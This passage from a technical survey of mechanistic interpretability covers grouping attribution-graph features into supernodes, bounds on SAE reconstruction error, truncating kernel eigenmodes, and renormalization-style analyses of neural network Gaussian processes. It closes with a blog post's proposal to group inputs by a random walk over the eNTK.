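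One reply is to allow only linear maps. This rules out lookup tables in most cases, but it assumes that the network represents the variables linearly. A linear map would miss an onion code even if the network used one. Sutter and colleagues point out that, with this restriction, causal abstraction depends on an assumption it can't test.

Another reply is to require more than a good match. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect such explanations to generalisation and prediction. There is no reason to expect a table fitted to one set of inputs to work on very different ones, so tests on new kinds of input are informative. Researchers can also fit the same type of map to an untrained network, as they do with probes, and discount whatever accuracy it achieves there. Neither check sets an exact limit on how complex a map may be,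 but together they exclude the cases that make the objection look decisive.

When an analyst merges nodes by adding up their effects, the map is about as simple as it can be, so the objection is weak. However, such a simple map may miss variables that the network spreads over many nodes.

### Grouping the nodes of an attribution graph

Anthropic's attribution graphs can contain hundreds of features for a single prompt, even after pruning. To make a graph readable, the researchers group features with related meanings and roles into *supernodes*. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", which together with features for capitals leads to "say Austin".

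The researchers formed these groups by hand, using the text that activates each feature and the feature's connections in the graph. To test the "Texas" group, they suppressed it and activated features for California that they had found with another prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". This is essentially an interchange intervention on a coarse variable, the U.S. state. It is better evidence for the group than similar feature labels would be.

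When nodes are merged, their direct effects add up because the graph holds the attention weights fixed. If three "Texas" features contribute 0.5, 0.3 and −0.1 to a later feature, the group contributes 0.7. But contributions with opposite signs cancel, which can hide features that matter individually. The sum is also correct only for the original prompt. On another prompt, the three features may be active in different proportions, and some may belong in a different group.

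Researchers have automated parts of this work for dictionary directions. Leask and colleagues' stitching links entries of two SAEs whose cosine similarity is high enough, and the connected sets form groups that can replace each other. Engels and colleagues also group entries by cosine similarity, and Bhalla and colleagues group them with an Ising model. A Tree SAE assigns specific entries to general ones during training.

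These methods can find families of related features without labels, even among tens of thousands of entries. However, similar directions and joint activity are not enough to decide which features to merge in a circuit. "Texas" and "California" may have similar directions, but merging them would lose the distinction between Austin and Sacramento. A feature for the word "Texas" and one for its cities may have dissimilar directions but the same effect on the answer. An automatic method for circuits would have to group features by their effects and then test the groups with interventions, as the researchers did by hand.

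### Bounds on what is left out

Coarse-graining into directions leaves out the reconstruction error and any entries the analyst drops. Each further step of matching pursuit reduces the reconstruction error or leaves it unchanged. Peng and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an SAE recovers certain features. Neither result limits how much the model's output can change when the error and the dropped entries are left out.

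An SAE that reconstructs 70% of the variance leaves an error whose typical length is √0.3, or about 0.55, times the typical distance of the activations from their mean. Worst-case bounds for deep networks are too loose to turn the size of this error into a useful limit of this kind, so researchers measure how much the model's average loss rises when they replace the activations with the reconstruction.

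Random testing gives a weak bound on how often errors occur, for both circuits and directions. If 10,000 randomly chosen tests produce no error above a given size, we can be 95% confident that such errors occur in less than about 0.03% of cases. The bound holds only for inputs and interventions drawn in the same way as those tested.

For circuits, strict bounds have been proved for very small models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers trained to output the largest of a few numbers. They used their understanding of the mechanism to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy over all possible inputs. A more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the many small deviations from the idealised mechanism. These have no simple structure, so a short proof has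 to assume they add up in the worst possible way.

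## Coarse-graining kernel eigenmodes

Kernel eigenmodes can be ranked by eigenvalue, so the obvious way to coarse-grain them is to drop those with the smallest eigenvalues. If a model's predictions follow a kernel formula, we can calculate the error each cutoff introduces and bound it for every possible input. No useful bound of this kind exists for directions and circuits in large networks.

### Kernel regression with fewer modes

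Kernel ridge regression predicts the answer for a new input x from n training inputs X and their targets y:

f(x) = K(x, X)[K(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹y

The constant σ² keeps the model from fitting the targets exactly. Gaussian process regression gives the same formula. It assumes that the unknown function is drawn from a normal distribution with covariance K and that each target contains independent noise of variance σ², then predicts the function's mean given the data.

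If the kernel matrix K(X, X) has modes ψⱼ with eigenvalues μⱼ, the prediction becomes

f(x) = Σⱼ [μⱼ / (μⱼ + σ²)] (ψⱼ·y) ψⱼ(x)

Keeping only the top k terms gives a coarser model. The modes are orthogonal, so dropping one term leaves the others unchanged, and lowering k from n one step at a time gives a series of increasingly coarse models. With σ² = 0, the full sum is the function that a lazily trained network computes when its outputs start at zero.

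The two-unit network's tangent kernel has eigenvalues 27 and 3. With σ² = 1 and targets of 1 for A and −1 for B, the full model predicts 0.75 and −0.75. Keeping only the top mode changes both predictions to 0, because the targets lie entirely along the other mode.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a limit on how much a cutoff can change the prediction at any input x:

|change| ≤ √K(x, x) · ‖y_dropped‖ · √μ / σ²

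Here y_dropped is the part of the targets along the dropped modes, and μ is the largest dropped eigenvalue. If K(x, x) and ‖y_dropped‖ are both 1, σ² is 0.1 and μ is 0.0001, no prediction changes by more than 0.1. This is a strict guarantee of the kind Greenspan and colleagues want. But it is a guarantee about kernel regression, so it applies to a neural network only to the extent that kernel regression describes the network.

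### Modes the data cannot determine

In *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel (2024) ask which modes a Gaussian process can learn from limited data. "Wilsonian" refers to the physicist Kenneth Wilson's method of averaging over variables one thin layer at a time, starting with the finest.

They use the kernel's modes over the whole distribution of inputs, scaled so that each mode's average squared value is 1. With n training inputs, the eigenvalue λₖ of such a mode is roughly μₖ/n. Before training, the mode's coefficient in the unknown function is normally distributed with variance λₖ. The n noisy targets also provide an estimate of this coefficient, with variance σ²/n. Combining the two in the usual way, by weighting each with the inverse of its variance, gives

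learned coefficient = [λₖ / (λₖ + σ²/n)] × true coefficient

The model learns half of the coefficient if λₖ = σ²/n and almost nothing if λₖ is far smaller. This formula is exact in the limit where n and σ² both grow while their ratio stays fixed.

If the eigenvalues are 1/k², the noise variance σ² is 0.1 and there are n = 1,000 samples, then σ²/n is 0.0001 and the threshold is at k = 100.

| Mode k | Eigenvalue | Fraction learned | Sum of all later eigenvalues |
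| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.095 |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 0.80 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 0.000025 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Although the model can't learn the late modes, they still affect the training targets. Each target is the sum of the kept modes' values, the dropped modes' values and the noise. If the dropped modes' values vary from one input to the next as if they were independent and normally distributed, the model can't distinguish them from noise. Their total variance c at a typical input is the sum of their eigenvalues, so we can drop these modes if we also replace the noise variance:

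σ² → σ² + c

Jefferson and colleagues derive this rule by removing modes in successive thin layers, each with a total variance far below σ². In the example, dropping everything after mode 100 raises the noise variance from 0.1 to 0.11. That moves the threshold slightly, to about k = 95, and lowers the learned fraction of mode 50 from 0.80 to 0.78.

The rule is only approximate this close to the threshold, because the model still learns almost half of mode 101. An older formula by Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) has no sharp cutoff and counts the unlearned fraction of every mode as noise, which gives an effective noise variance of about 0.117. Cutting at mode 1,000 would be safer, because the model learns less than 1% of each dropped mode.

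The threshold is an implicit cutoff in Greenspan and colleagues' sense, and it doesn't require a gap in the spectrum. The eigenvalues in the example fall smoothly, and the amount of data determines how many of them matter. But the threshold doesn't depend on the targets, so it shows which modes the model *could* use, not which it does use. Modes 1 and 10 differ in eigenvalue by a factor of 100, yet the model learns at least 99% of each. The targets determine which of the two contributes more to the output.

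If the data contain no noise, the only effective noise comes from the dropped modes. In the example, the eigenvalues after mode k add up to about 1/k, so the threshold is where 1/k² = 1/(kn), or k = n. A thousand samples then determine about 1,000 modes instead of 100. If the squared target coefficients also fall as 1/k², the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n when σ² is fixed. Jefferson and colleagues present this argument as heuristic because it uses their approximation at the edge of its validity, but the resulting exponent matches one that other researchers had derived by a different method.

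Dropped modes don't always behave like independent noise, as in the synthetic case used for the paper's only numerical test. The inputs are normally distributed numbers x, and the kernel has two modes, x and x² − 1. The second is hard to learn, but x determines it completely. It therefore adds more noise at extreme inputs than near ±1, and removing it requires a noise variance that depends on x.

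The target was x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, which is uncorrelated with both modes, so the standard theory predicts an average output of zero. The corrected theory predicts a small negative slope because it gives extreme inputs less weight. In simulated regressions with 100 data points each, the average output differed from zero. The effect is tiny, as the researchers acknowledge, and the test used no real data or neural network.

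### Adding a rescaling step

Jefferson and colleagues drop modes but do not rescale what remains, which is the second step of renormalisation. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025) add this step in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*. They assume that eigenvalues fall as a power of the mode index k, which is common in real datasets, and relabel the remaining modes after each cut so that the list regains its original length.

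Suppose the eigenvalues are 1/k² and n/σ² is 10,000, which puts the threshold at mode 100. If we cut a list of 1,000 modes to 500 and relabel mode k as 2k, the threshold moves to label 200. An uncut list would have its threshold at 200 if n/σ² were 40,000. Each halving therefore multiplies the effective value of n/σ² by 4, which makes it a relevant quantity.

They also go slightly beyond infinitely wide networks by adding a term of strength U that depends on the fourth power of the network's error. This term can represent a different loss function or the first correction due to finite width. U grows too, but some of its effects grow more slowly than others because the modes form a discrete list and the term couples them in pairs. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore assign U a *scaling interval* instead of the single growth rate such a quantity would have in physics. If the eigenvalues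 fall as 1/k² and the squared target coefficients as 1/k³, each halving multiplies the first-order effects of U by between 8 and 16.

More data moves the threshold further down the list, so fewer modes need to be removed before the cutoff reaches it, and U has less opportunity to grow. As the dataset grows, networks with different values of U should therefore behave more like each other and more like a Gaussian process. This gives the theory a fixed point, though it is the simplest possible one. Greenspan and colleagues weren't sure networks would have a fixed point.

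Convergence to this fixed point can be very slow. In the simulated example, the main part of the loss falls as n^(−1/6) and the slowest correction as n^(−1/3), so making the correction ten times smaller relative to the loss takes a million times as much data. The researchers warn that the corrections may be significant at any realistic dataset size.

Their simulations sampled the coefficients of the modes directly instead of training a network on real data. The renormalised theory predicted the average error of each mode better than either the Gaussian theory or a simple first-order correction. In a second test, they used the theory to adjust the noise and U of a system with 500 samples so that its errors should match those of a system with 1,000, and in simulation they did. This worked under strong regularisation, where the theory doesn't distinguish training error from test error. They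 left the comparison with real networks to future work.

Even with U, the modes are still those of the NNGP kernel, so this theory can describe how a network's performance depends on data without identifying the features that training creates.

Another line of work coarse-grains the weights. *Bayesian RG flow in neural network field theories* (Howard, Klinger and colleagues, 2025) orders changes to a network's parameters by Fisher information, which measures how easily data could reveal each change. For squared error with constant noise, the Fisher information matrix is JᵀJ/σ², so its eigenvectors are the weight directions paired with the tangent modes. Dropping the weight directions with the least Fisher information therefore means dropping the tangent modes with the smallest eigenvalues.

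### When fewer features predict better

The truncated models above are coarser in the sense of being less detailed, but they aren't necessarily less accurate. *Data coarse graining can improve model performance* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) studies a linear regression that can be solved exactly when the numbers of features and samples are both large. The features are independent and have equal variance, and each contributes to the target with its own coefficient. The researchers discard some features before fitting the model, in one of three orders.

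If q is the fraction of features kept, γ the ratio of features to samples before the cut, η the fraction of the signal's variance that remains, and S the ratio of signal to noise variance, the error without regularisation is

error / noise variance = [(1 − η)S + qγ] / (1 − qγ), for qγ < 1

The first term in the numerator is the signal lost with the discarded features, and qγ reflects the difficulty of estimating many coefficients from few samples. One of their simulations has 900 features, 1,200 samples, S = 4, and coefficients spread evenly between −1 and 1. The formula then gives:

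| Features kept | Weakest discarded first | Random order | Strongest discarded first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 60% | 1.3 | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| 40% | 1.7 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Discarding the weakest features first lowers the error until about 60% remain and then raises it. If there are initially more features than samples, the error also becomes infinite when the number of remaining features equals the number of samples, whatever the order of discarding. Regularisation removes this spike but not the benefit of discarding weak features. With the best ridge penalty, the error in the table's example is 1.15 with all the features and about 0.90 with 70% of them.

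An eigenvalue cutoff could not produce this improvement. All the features have the same variance, so the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are equal and can't be used to rank the features. Cutting by eigenvalue would be like discarding features at random, which only increases the error. The useful ranking comes from the true coefficients, which Nguyen and colleagues know because they built the model. They leave unequal variances, kernel methods and neural networks to future work.

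Prediction error is also the wrong observable for interpretability, where the coarse model should be compared with the network's own outputs. A truncated model that is more accurate than the network no longer reproduces the network's mistakes, which an analyst may want to understand.

### Following modes while the kernel changes

These results assume a fixed kernel, so they apply only approximately to a network that learns features. An analyst who truncates the final eNTK should therefore report both the error between the network and kernel regression with all the modes, and the error between that regression and its truncated version. The bound above covers only the second error.

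None of the three regression studies tests a trained language model. The closest experiment so far is Lin's on Gemma, but Lin did not test whether the top modes together reproduce the model's predictions. One could test this by fitting a kernel regression to Gemma's token scores, dropping modes starting with the lowest-ranked, and measuring on new passages how far the regression's predictions move from Gemma's.

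A changing kernel also makes it harder to say that a mode persists. To compare two checkpoints, we can compute each one's modes on the same inputs and use Lin's overlap score. Two groups of k modes score k if they span the same subspace and about k²/N if they are unrelated, where N is the number of inputs. For Lin's blocks of 56 modes on 841 inputs, these scores are 56 and about 3.7.

This works best when a clear gap separates the group's eigenvalues from the rest. A theorem by Davis and Kahan (1970) limits how far the space spanned by the group can turn, roughly to the size of the change in the kernel divided by the gap. Suppose three modes have eigenvalues 10, 9.9 and 1. A change of 0.1 in the kernel entry that couples the first two turns them by 32 degrees, but the plane they span stays the same, so the score is still 2, the maximum. The same change in the entry that couples the first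 and third modes turns those two by only 0.6 degrees.

Without a gap between the eigenvalues at the cutoff, the cutoff can cause a mismatch between the modes kept at different checkpoints. If two modes have eigenvalues 3 and 2 at one checkpoint and 2 and 3 at the next, the overlap between the top modes is 0 instead of 1, although only the eigenvalues have changed. Comparing every old mode with every new one reveals the swap.

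A mode that training creates is harder to trace. At any checkpoint, the full set of modes can represent every function on the N inputs, so a new mode can always be written exactly as a combination of the old ones. In Lin's quadratic network, the waves in a + b emerged from hundreds of modes that had almost equal eigenvalues before training, and no single one of those modes was their predecessor. Closely spaced checkpoints can show when the new group separates from the others, but tracing it further back is meaningless.

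Overlap can also change for reasons unrelated to what the network computes, because the balance between a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights can drift during training. Analysts should therefore convert each checkpoint to the same standard scale before comparing modes.

A fixed function g is often easier to follow than a mode. We can compute Lim and colleagues' availability score for g at every checkpoint to see whether the kernel becomes more sensitive to g, without matching modes between checkpoints. But we have to choose g first, either from a label or from the final network's modes, so this method can't discover features.

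### Grouping inputs with a random walk

A 2026 post on the personal blog Fruit of Preterition proposes coarse-graining the inputs into groups instead of cutting the list of modes. The post includes no experiments and credits Claude as a co-writer.

The method begins with the eNTK matrix for a set of inputs, with each entry optionally divided by the lengths of the two gradients so that only their alignment counts. Dividing each row by its sum turns the entries into probabilities for a random walk that usually steps between similar inputs. The walk rarely leaves a group of similar inputs. A further correction can reduce the influence of densely sampled regions.

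Suppose four inputs form two pairs. Each input has similarity 1 with itself, 0.8 with its partner and 0.1 with each of the other two. Each input's similarities add up to 2, so the walk stays where it is with probability 0.5, moves to the partner with probability 0.4 and leaves the pair with probability 0.1. The eigenvalues of the matrix of probabilities are 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. An eigenvalue λ corresponds to a process that fades over −1/ln λ steps, which is 4.5 steps for 0.8 and 0.4 steps for 0.1. The method finds two groups because two eigenvalues come before the large gap between 0.8 and 0.1.

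It then uses PCCA+, an algorithm from research on how molecules change shape, to give each input a degree of membership in each group. Each input's memberships add up to 1, and an input halfway between two groups belongs partly to both. The two groups form a smaller random walk, which leaves its current group with probability 0.1 at each step and has eigenvalues 1 and 0.8. Coarse-graining keeps the slow process and removes the fast ones, and one can repeat the procedure on the smaller walk.

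Groups may be easier to match across checkpoints than individual modes, because an analyst can compare the inputs each group contains. The post leaves open whether the groups become sharper during training and whether repeated coarse-graining leads to anything like a fixed point.

A more serious problem is that the gap in the walk's spectrum separates fast from slow movement between inputs, and the network doesn't move between inputs. Inputs A and B of the two-unit network have a similarity of 0.8, which gives a walk with eigenvalues 1 and 0.11. The method would group A and B together, although the network outputs 1 for A and −1 for B. Rescaling the first unit by 10 raises their similarity to 0.98 without changing either output.

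Negative kernel values are another problem, because probabilities can't be negative. The post suggests using the absolute value of the normalised kernel, but then two inputs with exactly opposite gradients count as identical. Setting negative values to zero would avoid this, but it would treat opposite inputs the same as unrelated ones.

The post also describes grouping inputs that lead to the same later behaviour, whether or not their gradients are similar. This would separate A from B. It requires a directed walk, from earlier states to later ones, and therefore a generalised version of PCCA+. The post describes this as the more ambitious approach and suggests trying similarity-based grouping first, on a single checkpoint of a small network.
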